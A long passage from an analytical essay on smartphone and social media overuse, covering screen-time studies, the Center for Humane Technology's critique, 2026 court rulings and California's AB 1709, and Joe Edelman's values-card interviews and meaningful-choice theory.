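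Cutting down may work better than stopping. *The influence of smartphone reduction on heart rate variability* (Dale, Haider and colleagues, 2025) summarises a trial in which 111 students kept their usual habits or limited their phone use to under two hours a day. Those who cut down reported better mental health. In a German trial described in *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups felt better than the control group, but four months later the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. If every minute of use did harm, giving up the phone should have helped more. However, the participants estimated their own phone use, which people are bad at doing.

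### Which minutes people regret

In *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?* (2018), Kai Lukoff and colleagues studied how meaningful people found different uses of their phones. They used interviews, logs of app use, and short questions that people answered on their phones during the day. People found their use less meaningful when they had picked up the phone out of habit to pass the time, and when they were watching entertainment or scrolling through social media without taking part. In interviews, they described a loss of autonomy. Some also said that a few meaningless minutes could be worthwhile as an escape from a bad situation.

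Two people can scroll through the same feed for ten minutes, one by reflex and the other to recover from a horrible meeting, and their phones will record the same screen time. The psychologist Andrew Przybylski, quoted by Our World in Data, compares counting screen time to studying obesity by measuring "food time". Screen time is a reasonable warning sign for someone who already thinks she uses an app too much, but it is a poor general measure of harm and a worse measure of worth, since Nadia's best Sunday has the most screen time.

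Allcott and colleagues want more research on how to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. Their test is whether people, choosing in advance, would want to allow themselves more of something or restrict it. Kleinberg and colleagues make much the same distinction in their model, between a feed that stays interesting for longer and one that is harder to stop using.

### The case for setting a limit anyway

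A limit is more informative than a count of minutes because it records what a person wants on reflection. When Nadia decides on Saturday that she wants ten minutes of email on Sunday, she chooses before the temptation arrives. She doesn't have to give a reason, so the limit reveals much less about her than a record of her values would. This should reassure people who worry about data collection, as some critics of Edelman's 2016 talk do. A limit is also easy to understand, and since an adult sets it for herself and can change it, nobody else has to decide what is good for her.

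A limit has to be firm enough to help but not so firm that people abandon it. In the 2020 experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Allcott and colleagues are now using these groups to study the trade-off. They expect that even a short delay can help if temptation fades quickly, while still letting people use the app when they need it. Harris had asked for this kind of friction in 2013.

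A limit on one person's phone use does little to change how other people use theirs. If Nadia limits her time on Instagram but her friends arrange everything there, she may miss invitations. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, addresses this by asking parents to promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. The promise takes effect only once ten families in the same grade have signed. Most smartphone-reduction trials have changed one person's use while their friends carried on as before. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health*, a trial protocol from May 2026, describes the results so far as inconclusive and sets out a plan to randomise whole groups of young friends together.

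## The Center for Humane Technology's case against social media

Tristan Harris's organisation, Time Well Spent, had become the Center for Humane Technology by the time Apple and Google announced their timers. The Center dates its founding to 2018, when Harris joined two other technologists, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. Its focus shifted from whether people were glad of the time they spent on a product to the damage the product did.

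### From Time Well Spent to "human downgrading"

The Center's first campaign was "The Truth About Tech", which it ran with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. *Early Facebook and Google Employees Form Coalition to Fight What They Built* (Bowles, 2018) reported plans to lobby and to run advertisements at 55,000 public schools, warning students, parents and teachers about dangers such as depression. Red Herring quoted the claim on the Center's website that the race for attention was eroding "mental health, democracy, social relationships, and our children". According to Common Dreams (2018), the coalition would also lobby for a federal bill ordering research on technology and children's health, and for a California bill to control bots.

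The Center also announced a "Ledger of Harms", a website for engineers who were uneasy about what they were building. It collected research on topics such as attention, mental health, relationships, politics and children. Because it listed only harms, an engineer could learn that a feature had a downside, but not whether people would be better off without it.

In August 2018, on the day Facebook and Instagram announced their time trackers, Harris addressed a San Francisco conference of people who wanted to build a web that no large company controlled. Quartz reports that he didn't mention Facebook's announcement. He warned the audience that if they rebuilt existing systems without facing the loneliness, addiction, polarisation and conspiracy theories those systems produced, they would only decentralise the harms and make them impossible to track.

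The following April, Harris named the whole list "human downgrading". Axios' *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019) describes a crowd of 300 in a San Francisco jazz hall, many of them academics, charity leaders and longtime critics of technology, with a few people from Apple, Google and Twitter. In *Humane*, the transcript of the talk, Harris complained that public debate had become a "cacophony of grievances and scandals" and said he wanted a common understanding of the problem. He proposed that competition for attention produces harms that reinforce one another. *Technology ethics campaigners offer plan to fight 'human downgrading'* (Menn, 2019) reported that Harris and Raskin saw human downgrading at the root of a dozen worsening problems, and wanted companies and regulators to reconsider both design and financial incentives.

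IAPP's *Is tech 'downgrading humans'?* quotes a Wired interview in which Harris said the problems wouldn't go away without "the language as a lever". The phrase "human downgrading" made his argument easier to remember but harder to test, because evidence for one of the dozen problems can look like evidence for all of them.

Jeff Orlowski's documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which Netflix released in September 2020, took the argument to a far larger audience. The film mixes interviews with Harris and other former insiders with acted scenes about Ben, a teenager who promises his mother to stay off his phone for a week. Three men, who represent an algorithm's goals of engagement, growth and advertising, look for a way to get him back. They send him news of his ex-girlfriend and he gives in. He then starts watching political videos, and the police eventually arrest him at a protest.

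Facebook published a rebuttal that October. It argued that a company trying to addict its users would hardly have changed its News Feed in a way that cut use by 50 million hours a day, though the drop came before the new ranking.

### The argument in four premises

Ben's story runs together four claims that need separate evidence.

1. Companies that sell advertising earn more when people use their products for longer.
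2. They therefore build products that people use more than they would choose to on reflection.
3. The extra use injures people, especially children, by harming their sleep, concentration, friendships and mental health.
4. Ranking by engagement also spreads outrage and falsehood, which harms people whether or not they use the product.

The Center concludes that self-discipline won't solve the problem and that companies' incentives have to change.

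The claim about advertising is the easiest to support. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709*, an analysis of a bill on children's social media, explains the motive: "more engagement means more ad sales means more profits." But advertising can't be the only cause. Netflix carried no advertisements when it released the film, and it still started the next episode automatically. Harris's warning to the builders of a decentralised web also implies that a product can do harm without advertisers.

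Allcott and colleagues' experiment with limits and payments also provides good evidence of overuse. But cutting down barely changed participants' wellbeing, so evidence that people overuse an app is weak evidence that it is making them ill.

As evidence of social damage, the Center's paper *Technology is Downgrading Humanity* cites MIT research which found that false news travels faster than true news on Twitter. The researchers studied stories shared between 2006 and 2017. For most of that period Twitter showed the newest tweets first, so people's own decisions about what to retweet must explain much of the difference. The retweet button is also a design choice, but changing the business model or the ranking wouldn't necessarily have slowed false news down.

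### Exploited attention or missing meaning

The Center's four claims belong to the attention-harm framing, and Joe Edelman's work belongs to the meaning-provision framing.

| | Attention-harm framing | Meaning-provision framing |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the problem | A product exploits a weakness and injures its user or other people | People lack good ways to live by their sources of meaning, even if nothing injures them |
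| What evidence would show it | People exceed their own limits, or do better once a feature is gone | People say what they attend to when life is going well, and whether the product makes that easier |
| What remedy follows | Restrict the feature, change the incentive, compensate the injured | Design different settings, and pay companies for what people find meaningful there |
| Where it fails | The result may be safe and still not worth anyone's time | The evidence is personal and hard to verify, and third parties can drop out of view |

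If Ben's phone sends him one notification too many, someone focused on preventing harm would ban that kind of notification. The ban might well help him through the week, but he would still be alone in his bedroom, missing his ex-girlfriend. An approach based on meaning would involve asking what he had with her and where else he might find it. Edelman later developed an interview method for such questions, though it would be little use to Ben's mother, who needs him to sleep tonight.

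The attention-harm framing is easier to campaign on. Doctors can diagnose depression and courts can compensate an injury, but no court could order Instagram to help Ben be a better friend. This may be one reason the Center moved towards the harm framing, along with Harris's growing belief that companies wouldn't reform voluntarily.

The Center never entirely gave up the other aim. Menn reports that its founders also wanted companies to do more to connect people in positive ways. They said much less about how to tell whether a company had succeeded.

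### Reform by insiders

Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel published an early and influential attack on the Center, *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself*, in the Guardian in May 2018. They argued that the Center's founders treated a problem of power as a problem of design, and that even with better designers, a handful of companies would still control people's digital lives. They also distrusted the word "humane" because it suggests a fixed human nature that experts can protect from technology, when people have always changed along with their tools. They wanted the public to have more control over the companies.

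They also thought Facebook could profit from time well spent, because a shorter visit with more interaction may be worth more to advertisers. Zuckerberg had said much the same when he announced the News Feed change.

The Center can reply that outside critics need allies inside the companies. Axios observed that the humane technology movement would need people within the large companies to demand change, and much of what the public knows about Facebook's ranking comes from documents that a former employee released. Still, the insiders' early successes were mostly timers that anyone could override. Stronger measures came later from juries, state attorneys general and a legislature. Tarnoff and Weigel were largely right that the pressure would have to come from outside the companies, though none of those measures changed who owns them.

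### Repeating the industry's boasts

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims about its products but treats them as dangers. *The Social Dilemma* was one of his examples. Social media companies tell advertisers that they can predict and change what people do. The critics interviewed in the film agree, and in its fictional scenes the three men who represent the algorithm in Ben's phone almost always succeed in influencing him. If the companies are exaggerating, critics who believe them make the companies look more powerful than they are and draw attention away from less dramatic problems.

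Vinsel's objection weakens Harris's comparison of a recommender to AlphaGo more than it weakens the Center's claim about overuse. The comparison is exactly the kind of claim Vinsel had in mind. Winning at Go is a well-defined task, and nobody has shown that a feed can steer a particular teenager into a political movement. The overuse claim is more modest, because a notification only has to bring some people back a little more often than they would like. A company can find one that does by testing a few hundred versions. Allcott and colleagues also measured overuse without relying on the companies' claims about themselves.

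### Small average effects on wellbeing

Psychologists have argued for years about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, so Orben and Przybylski ran the alternatives and compared the results. Digital technology use was associated with at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which corresponds to a tiny correlation of about $\sqrt{0.004} \approx 0.06$. Even this correlation could arise because unhappy teenagers use their phones more.

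Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that the analysis mixed social media with television and other screen use. They found larger associations when they looked only at girls and social media. This is a reasonable correction, but it doesn't settle the direction of causation.

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin came closer to establishing cause by studying Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges from 2004. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations when their college got access. Because whole colleges got access at once, the study captures effects on a social group that most experiments on individuals miss. But early Facebook had no autoplaying videos, no "like" button and, until September 2006, no News Feed. The researchers attribute the harm to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. If they are right, removing the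 features that the Center criticised most would not have prevented this harm.

A small average effect can also include serious harm to some users. Deactivating Facebook before the 2020 election produced an average gain of 0.06 standard deviations. That could happen if everyone gained 0.06, or if one person in ten gained 0.6 and the rest gained nothing. In the second case, a tenth of users would have a serious complaint, and most people would still be right to say that Facebook didn't bother them.

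In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research didn't show social media changes adolescent health across the population. The Center's claim that social media badly hurts some people fits the evidence better than its claim that social media badly hurts a whole generation.

### What the courts treated as the wrong

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered the case of one such person, a 20-year-old known in court as KGM or Kaley, who had begun watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), jurors decided that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. They awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230, part of a 1996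 federal law, shields platforms from liability for what users post.

The Los Angeles jurors found that careless design had injured a particular person, so they didn't need to decide how social media affects the average teenager. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that they also found malice and fraud, after seeing internal messages in which an Instagram employee wrote, "We're basically pushers." Nearly 2,500 similar plaintiffs are waiting in the same consolidated case. In June, the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. Meta filed notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

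A jury in Santa Fe had found against Meta one day earlier, for a different reason. KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and misled the public about the risks of sexual exploitation and of harm to young users' mental health. The wrong was mainly deception, so a company that had been frank about the same product would have had a better defence. ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* reports that the $375 million penalty was $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations.

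In August a New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled in the second part of the case that Meta had also created a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* quotes him comparing the company's platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its walls. The comparison is close to the Center's claim about social damage. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment, and to set monthly limits on teenagers' use.

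But Biedscheid didn't order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, because he thought Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). He had found that addictive algorithms were part of the nuisance, yet he could restrict only how long teenagers were exposed to them. Meta has said it will appeal both New Mexico decisions. (The $25 billion that a judge ordered it to pay the state in October, which Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports, concerns privacy and content moderation on Facebook.)

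Meta also settled with nearly all US states in August. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that the settlement will cost up to $17.1 billion according to New York, or about $18 billion according to Meta. The settlement gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and the option of a feed without an algorithm. Part of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting the same measures and making matching payments, and neither had joined by early November. Meta's terms seem to reflect the arms race that Harris described to Google in 2013.

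### California's law on addictive features

California went further with Assembly Bill 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Common Sense Media, the Center's partner in 2018, co-sponsored it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1709* (2026) traces the idea to Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, and traces that ban partly to Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. California's legislators began with a similar ban but narrowed it. A platform may give someone under 16 an account if it withholds "addictive features", meaning autoplay, an "addictive feed" and any feature the attorney general adds later.

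Offering the feature is itself a violation of AB 1709, so prosecutors don't have to show that a child was injured. They can seek up to $50,000 for each minor affected by a knowing violation, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026). The legislature does claim in its findings that social media affects mental health across the population, a conclusion the National Academies committee had declined to draw.

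Suppose Inés, a 15-year-old in Fresno, loves skateboarding. The law allows her app to show her videos by skaters she has asked to follow and to answer her searches, but not to use her viewing history to suggest a skater she has never heard of. The platform can therefore act on what she expressly requests but not on what it infers from her behaviour, which amounts to rejecting revealed preference for children.

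The same rule could block a better feed. A designer might ask Inés what she cares about in skating, store her answer, and use it to find her older skaters who explain their falls patiently. That feed would also rely on lasting information about her, so it would probably count as addictive. The companies might avoid the rule by arguing that the law covers only "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement", but the definition goes on to list personalised feeds regardless of their purpose.

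On 4 November Google, Meta and TikTok each sued to block AB 1709, relying on the First Amendment and Section 230. Meta objects that the state is overriding its editorial judgement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026), TikTok's complaint describes a mother who has set a 30-minute daily limit and approved a feed that introduces her daughter to new musicians and science educators. An earlier California law, SB 976, allows such feeds with a parent's consent, but AB 1709 doesn't. The example obviously serves TikTok's interests, but it is a fair one.

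The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, separately argues in *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026) that the bill threatens the privacy and free speech of all Californians. Platforms must check a user's age before providing an addictive feature, so adults will have to go through the check too.

The companies lost an early ruling over SB 976 on 5 August, when Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law. He reasoned that a feed expresses the users' speech instead of the company's, and described it as "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (quoted in Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, 2026). Harris would probably dislike the metaphor, since people don't always want what they look at, and a feed built from where drivers look would be full of car crashes. Masnick's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*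 (2026) attacked the ruling and argued that the science doesn't support laws against social media addiction.

EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* says the November suits mostly repeat arguments that Davila rejected. A federal appeals court will probably hear the SB 976 case in spring 2027. Atkins (2026) reports in *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* that on 3 December California's lawyers refused to postpone AB 1709, which takes effect on 1 January, and accused the companies of waiting too long to sue.

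## Values cards and interviews about sources of meaning

California's law requires companies to withhold certain features from children, but doesn't specify what to offer them. Joe Edelman has spent years working on what to offer. In 2017 he began teaching designers how to learn what people find meaningful and build products around it, first in courses called Human Systems and then at the School for Social Design, an online school he founded. Most of his students paid to attend, and some worked at Facebook, Google, Mozilla and Khan Academy. In Wright's podcast episode *Joe Edelman on Designing Meaningful Things* (2022), Edelman explains that students spent the first month learning to measure whether people found a product meaningful, and the second learning to redesign it.

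### Why Edelman measures attention

Edelman thinks most of what designers measure is too easy to manipulate. In *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations*, he points out that a company can pressure people into almost any behaviour. It can also manipulate their feelings, goals and desires, often by creating a social norm. If everyone at a company retreat believes good colleagues open up, people will want to open up and may feel pleased afterwards, even if opening up doesn't matter to them.

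He concludes that none of these can be what people care about most deeply. For behaviour, he imagines someone else controlling our bodies. Most of us would refuse this, even if the controller made us do all the right things. The example is persuasive about behaviour, but the general argument goes too far. A drug can take away pain, and pain still matters a great deal. We have good reason to distrust something as a measure if it is easy to manipulate, but it may still be important.

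Edelman decided to record people's attentional policies, the things they look for when choosing. In his example of the chain of bars, a branch could raise its count of smiles by hiring a comedian. If the chain instead asked guests whether they had been able to notice what was on their friends' minds, the comedian would probably lower that score, because everyone would be watching the stage.

Edelman accepts that companies can manipulate attention too, so he also checks why people attend to something and whether they have found it meaningful in the past.

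### What goes on a card

A values card has a short title, followed by a list of what a person attends to when living by a source of meaning. The bottom of the card describes how life gets better when they do. One of Edelman's own cards is for "deep work", by which he means working for many years on something that may never succeed. The table paraphrases and groups the items in that card's list.

| Where he looks | What he attends to |
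|---|---|
| In himself | Questions he is curious enough to pursue for months or years without quick results |
| In the research | Methods that make progress on those questions, and ways of framing them that open up new directions |
| Among other people | Earlier thinkers who cared about the same questions, colleagues he can think with patiently, and a wider community doing bold and careful work |
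| In his surroundings | Days with enough free time, and places that are quiet enough |

The detail matters because a word like "creativity" covers very different activities. Edelman imagines Bilal, who misses trading quick ideas with a friend, and Florencia, who has had enough of that and wants deep work. Bilal needs a lively place to try out brainstorming partners, while Florencia needs a quiet one with people who know her work well. An app meant to make both of them "more creative" would probably disappoint one of them.

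A designer can also turn the card into survey questions, such as "Did you meet anyone you could think with patiently?" Interviews are slow, but Edelman told Wright that a survey based on them could go to tens of thousands of users.

Edelman also expects people to have far fewer sources of meaning than preferences. He gives the example of someone who loves walking in forests and prefers Joe Biden to Donald Trump because they think Trump's election would lead to the forests being cut down. The preference, unlike the love of forests, depends on a political prediction that may be wrong. A card about the forests would help someone design a park for this person, but it can't replace their vote.

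### The interview

*Values Elicitation Technique (VETing)*, part of Edelman's online textbook, explains how a small team can interview someone and write a values card. It includes an invented interview with a man called Owen as an example.

The team asks Owen about a meaningful moment, preferably one that lasted between five minutes and an hour. He describes a Saturday when his 14-year-old niece, Tess, repaired her bike in his yard. He could see what was wrong but chose to let her work it out.

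The interviewers then ask what he was paying attention to. Owen says he was watching for signs that Tess was stuck but still curious, and trying to think of questions she could answer by looking at the bike. Each interviewer sorts Owen's words into the three columns of the *VET Worksheet*.

| Context | Attention | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Helping someone I love learn something | Whether she is stuck but still curious; questions she can answer for herself | She gets more confident, we laugh a lot, and I see how she thinks |

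Next, the interviewers try to combine the columns into a sentence: when Owen approaches this context with an eye for these things, life gets better in these ways. The first interviewer to form the sentence interrupts to check it with him. Under the worksheet's instructions, interviewers also repeat their notes to the subject at each step and ask what to discard.

An interview can also start with a strong emotion. Edelman reads anger as a sign that something is blocking a way a person wants to live, sadness as a sign that they are far from living that way, and gratitude as a sign that they have come into contact with it. Nathan Vanderpool, one of the first two people Edelman trained, gives the example of Tim, who is embarrassed about bossing people around. Tim values kindness, but he was trying to meet an expectation that he be a good leader. An interviewer could ask him when he last had to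 choose between the two, and what he would have noticed if he had been kind.

This is a sensible way to begin, but Edelman's claim that every feeling points to something that could go on a card is too broad, since people are sometimes angry because they have slept too little.

### The three checks

Interviewers first check whether the card matches what Owen actually pays attention to and bases his choices on. They ask him about another time he did this, a time when something else was more important, and how he used to behave. Owen says he used to fix everything for Tess, and that he would still grab the wheel if her fingers were near the spokes. Someone who has lived this way should be able to name such exceptions, while someone who just likes the idea of being patient may struggle to.

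The second check is whether Owen has many loosely connected reasons, and would carry on if he lost any one of them, or has one specific aim. He could act the same way on Saturday for very different reasons.

| Why Owen lets Tess work it out | What his answer suggests |
|---|---|
| She needs the bike by Monday, and she works faster when he stays out of it | A goal |
| His sister thinks good uncles don't take over | A social norm, which he has a goal of complying with |
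| He sees how she thinks, she is proud of herself, they laugh, and he likes being with her in this way | A source of meaning |

The third check is whether the card connects to meaningful experiences in his life. In the textbook's version, which is stricter than the one in Edelman's lecture, the team asks Owen whether the moment would still have been meaningful if his attention had been elsewhere. Suppose he says yes, because Tess's parents had just separated and she seemed happy for the first time in weeks. Then the team has missed the main source of meaning in his story, even if everything on the card is true, and they should go back and ask about that instead.

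These checks seem good at catching a goal or norm that someone has recently picked up, but they are less reliable for norms a person has lived with for decades. Wright tried the interview on his parents-in-law and found that they valued being hard workers and would still feel good about working if the outcome were taken away. That sounds like a source of meaning, but a lifetime of praise for hard work could produce the same answer. Wright enjoyed the conversation and thought it reached things that mattered to them, but found it hard to separate their values from their ideology.

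Edelman replied that his students also need a lot of practice to separate the two. He doesn't require a source of meaning to be free of outside influence. He said Couchsurfing had inspired many people to value hospitality, which is different from pressuring them into it. This is reasonable, because everyone learns their values from somewhere. But a person who has fully absorbed a social pressure may not be able to tell it from a source of meaning.

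Edelman also conceded in an interview with Greenberg (2024), *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning*, that valuing something for its own sake and valuing it for what it brings are two ends of a spectrum. He put having a spouse somewhere in the middle, since people mostly value the ways of relating that marriage makes possible. Even a thoughtful person may therefore give an unclear answer to the second check.

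Spencer Greenberg raised a different problem. Some people care deeply about living a long time, while others say that a sudden, painless death would be bad only for the people they left behind. Edelman wasn't sure this was a difference in sources of meaning, because he looks for choices that people found meaningful to make. His method is meant to capture ways of living, so it can miss outcomes that people care about just as much. For example, few things matter more to a mother watching her toddler near a pond than keeping the child safe.

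### Funnels, tubes and spaces

Once designers have a card, they can ask which parts of a product should support it. Edelman distinguishes three kinds of design. A funnel moves everyone towards the same goal, like a supermarket checkout. A tube speeds each person to their own goal, like a Google search. A space is a setting that people wouldn't want to hurry through, such as a jam session or a talk around a campfire. People would miss something meaningful if they sped it up or sent somebody else, even if it isn't pleasant.

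Most products combine tubes and spaces. A messaging app is a tube when someone needs to tell a friend that the train is late. It can also be a space for thinking about which friends to keep in touch with, and what kind of correspondence to have with each. Edelman argues that designers overlook the second use because people describe their goals much more readily than their sources of meaning. For example, a customer can easily explain that search is too slow, and the company will build a faster one.

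Edelman's main example is a retreat where scientists can do deep work. They apply, pay, travel there, attend a welcome ceremony and choose their rooms, then work in the library and talk over tea. Edelman would draw this as a diagram, mark each part as a funnel, tube or space, and write down a goal for every funnel and a source of meaning for every space.

The diagram immediately shows a problem with the welcome ceremony. If people haven't chosen their rooms yet, some will spend the ceremony worrying about getting a bad one. Edelman calls this "crowding out", when a goal or a norm takes the attention that people would otherwise give to a source of meaning. Other parts of the retreat have the same problem:

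- If funders attend all week, scientists will spend their time in the tea room looking for money. Edelman would invite the funders for one day, ideally the first.
- If scientists feel they must show interest in everyone's research, they may spend the week being polite. Asking them to rate each other at the end would make this worse, especially if the ratings had consequences.

An organiser could follow all of this practical advice without accepting Edelman's theory of values. The theory helps most with deciding what to protect. At a retreat for finding investors, the funders should stay all week.

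### Hard steps

Removing distractions may not be enough. A scientist could have a quiet library and a free week but no idea which question to work on. Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Introducing Hard Steps*, a chapter of the same textbook, defines hard steps as actions that a person must take to live by a value and that some environments make difficult. It sorts them into four types: getting information, reflecting and deciding, creating the right setting or mood, and building a relationship.

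To do deep work, a scientist has to find a question that will stay interesting for years, assess methods, win a job or grant that allows enough time, and recruit colleagues who can give useful criticism. Edelman suggests that the retreat could hold a workshop to help people find their deepest questions and a daily meeting where they help each other design experiments. In the tea room, they could wear badges with their questions on them.

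The badges could also backfire, by Edelman's own reasoning. If everyone's question is on display, people may choose one that sounds impressive. An organiser could keep the badges and ask in a survey whether people wrote down the questions they really think about.

*Introducing Hard Steps* shows how to find such steps from a detailed story. Its narrator wants to run an event where people can meet business partners and be vulnerable with each other. He starts by recalling how he managed this with a stranger at a dance workshop. He saw her struggling with the choreography, and after the class he mentioned a time when he couldn't keep up either. The general step is showing compassion. He then imagines a version of the business event where someone reads out anonymous stories of founders' hardships and other people respond with their own.

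In another, less promising version, everyone puts their head in very cold water and then tells the group about a recent embarrassment. A shy founder would probably comply to avoid looking unfriendly, which is the kind of social pressure Edelman's lecture warns about. This version also seems to break the textbook's rule that a design should leave the hard step to participants and not turn it into a performance.

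The textbook's sketches are for particular events, but Edelman thinks the same hard steps apply in very different settings. To show this, he redesigns Twitter for deep work. He imagines the researcher Andy Matuschak looking at one of his own old tweets, with a box underneath asking whether his thinking has evolved. Matuschak selects earlier tweets on the same subject, names the people who helped him change his mind, and posts the result as an "evolution thread".

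A reader could see which questions Matuschak has kept working on for years, which would help her decide whether to work with him. The people he credits would learn that their feedback was useful, which, like his long-term interests, is hard to tell from a count of likes.

Twitter's users might also start changing their minds in public to look thoughtful, or crediting famous people to get their attention. Edelman offers the feature as an illustration and gives no trial results. A company could test it by giving it to half of a group of researchers, then asking everyone a year later whether they had found someone new to work with.

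### Meaningful choice

Edelman's paper *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* applies the same ideas to economics. His home page dates it to 2022, but a draft from August 2021 contains the main argument. Revealed preference starts with the option a person picks, while Edelman starts earlier, with how the person arrived at the options they considered. For example, someone who makes a witty remark has usually decided beforehand to look for witty things to say, and that decision may reveal more about them than the remark does.

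The paper calls a judgement instrumental when a person thinks one thing will help cause another, and constitutive when they think one thing is part of another.

| Term | Meaning | Owen's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attentional policy | Something a person looks for when choosing in a certain context | What he looks for when he helps Tess |
| Instrumental attentional policy | One a person adopts to bring about a particular result | Watching her fingers near the spokes, so that she doesn't get hurt |
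| Constitutive attentional policy | One a person adopts because they judge it part of living or relating well | Looking for questions she can answer for herself |
| Meaningful choice | A choice that a person reached mainly through constitutive attentional policies | Letting her repair the bike |

Edelman argues that attentional policies keep one of the strengths of revealed preference, because they reflect real trade-offs. For example, he would like to be kind, honest, humble and inspiring whenever he speaks, but he can't attend to all of these at once.

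He then proposes an alternative to the usual preference relation. Suppose that a person considers a set of options $S$ and picks $x$. Revealed preference says that she prefers $x$ to every other option $y$ in $S$. One way to write Edelman's stricter relation is

$$x \succ_M y \quad\text{if she picks } x \text{ over } y \text{ and her choice of } x \text{ is meaningful.}$$

Edelman gives the example of Janet, who takes a job at "Soulcrushingjobs.com" because she has to feed her children, and who says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. He would first check whether taking responsibility is a constitutive policy for her, then ask which options she considered. He expects her to have considered a wider variety if she was looking for ways to take responsibility than if she was looking for any job that paid. In the second case, her choice reflects her situation more than her values,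 and it shouldn't count as a preference for Soulcrushingjobs.com.

A short list may also mean that Janet had few options. In a town with one employer and no affordable childcare, someone can look hard for ways to take responsibility and find only one. Judging motives by the length of the list could make poor people's choices look less meaningful than they are.

Counting only meaningful choices could also lead to bad decisions. Imagine that a warehouse employs 100 people, 90 of whom took the first job they could find, while a nursery employs 40 people who all looked specifically for work caring for children. Under revealed preference, the warehouse gets 100 choices and the nursery gets 40. Under Edelman's relation, the warehouse gets only 10, while the nursery still gets 40. Edelman wants this result because it gives the warehouse no credit for its workers' desperation. But a government that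 used his count to decide which employer to save would choose the nursery, and all 100 warehouse workers would lose their jobs.

It would help to ask people, as Edelman suggests, whether they wish their situation had been different whenever they make a choice that isn't meaningful. Janet might say that she needs the job now and would like a better one. Edelman admits he doesn't know how to include such answers in a calculation of welfare.

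Edelman says his account of values draws most clearly on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. Taylor described how people use evaluative terms to see some options as noble and others as drab, and Chang studied how people choose using such terms and sometimes develop new ones. David Velleman helped him explain why people and societies would have values at all, and the psychologist James J. Gibson influenced his view of attention. The Psychology of Technology Institute also names Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen as influences on his courses. Sen argued that preferences don't contain enough information for good social decisions, and proposed judging a society by what people are able to do and be. Edelman agrees with the criticism but says Sen's categories are too coarse to guide the design of an app and don't separate what people find meaningful from what social norms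 push them to do.

### What people say about themselves

All three checks rely on what people say about themselves. Wright worried about this because people often invent reasons after they act, and he thought behaviour was the real test. Edelman answered that the same behaviour can fit several explanations. An economist can describe almost any act as self-interested by changing the assumed payoffs, so at some point it makes sense to listen to the person. He also told Greenberg that he checks values against reality by looking for them in people's choices.

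Wright asked whether people who say they value honesty are honest. Edelman replied that someone could lie for three years and still truthfully call honesty a source of meaning, if they find it freeing and real on the rare occasions when they tell the truth. This is plausible, but it leaves the interviewer with little behaviour to check, because a person who merely likes to think of himself as honest could tell the same story.

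The interviewers may influence the answers too. They know what a card should look like, and they are hurrying to complete one from Owen's words. Reading the card back to him helps, but people tend to accept flattering descriptions of themselves. Two teams could interview him separately about the same Saturday, and someone who had never met him could judge whether their cards described the same source of meaning. If the cards usually differed, they would reflect the interviewers as much as Owen.

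Edelman told Wright that he had done hundreds of these interviews, perhaps a thousand, and that people's values were mostly "really good", though he acknowledged that he didn't have much empirical data on this. The interview format may partly explain his impression. An interviewer asks for a meaningful moment and discards anything that looks like a norm or a narrow goal, and few people would tell a stranger that they enjoyed humiliating a rival. Wright pointed out that people can also find meaning in terrible things, and a pleasant set of cards doesn't rule that out.

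### Do the products work better?

The clearest evidence about the courses is unfavourable and comes from Edelman himself. At the end of his lecture, he says he took people's money and delivered "mixed results", because the methods were clumsy at first and the teaching was later only so-so. He thinks both were good after about four years, and gives much of the credit to Ben Gabbai and Sam Oshinake, who led the school's design. His candour makes the rest of his account more believable, but he is still judging his own method.

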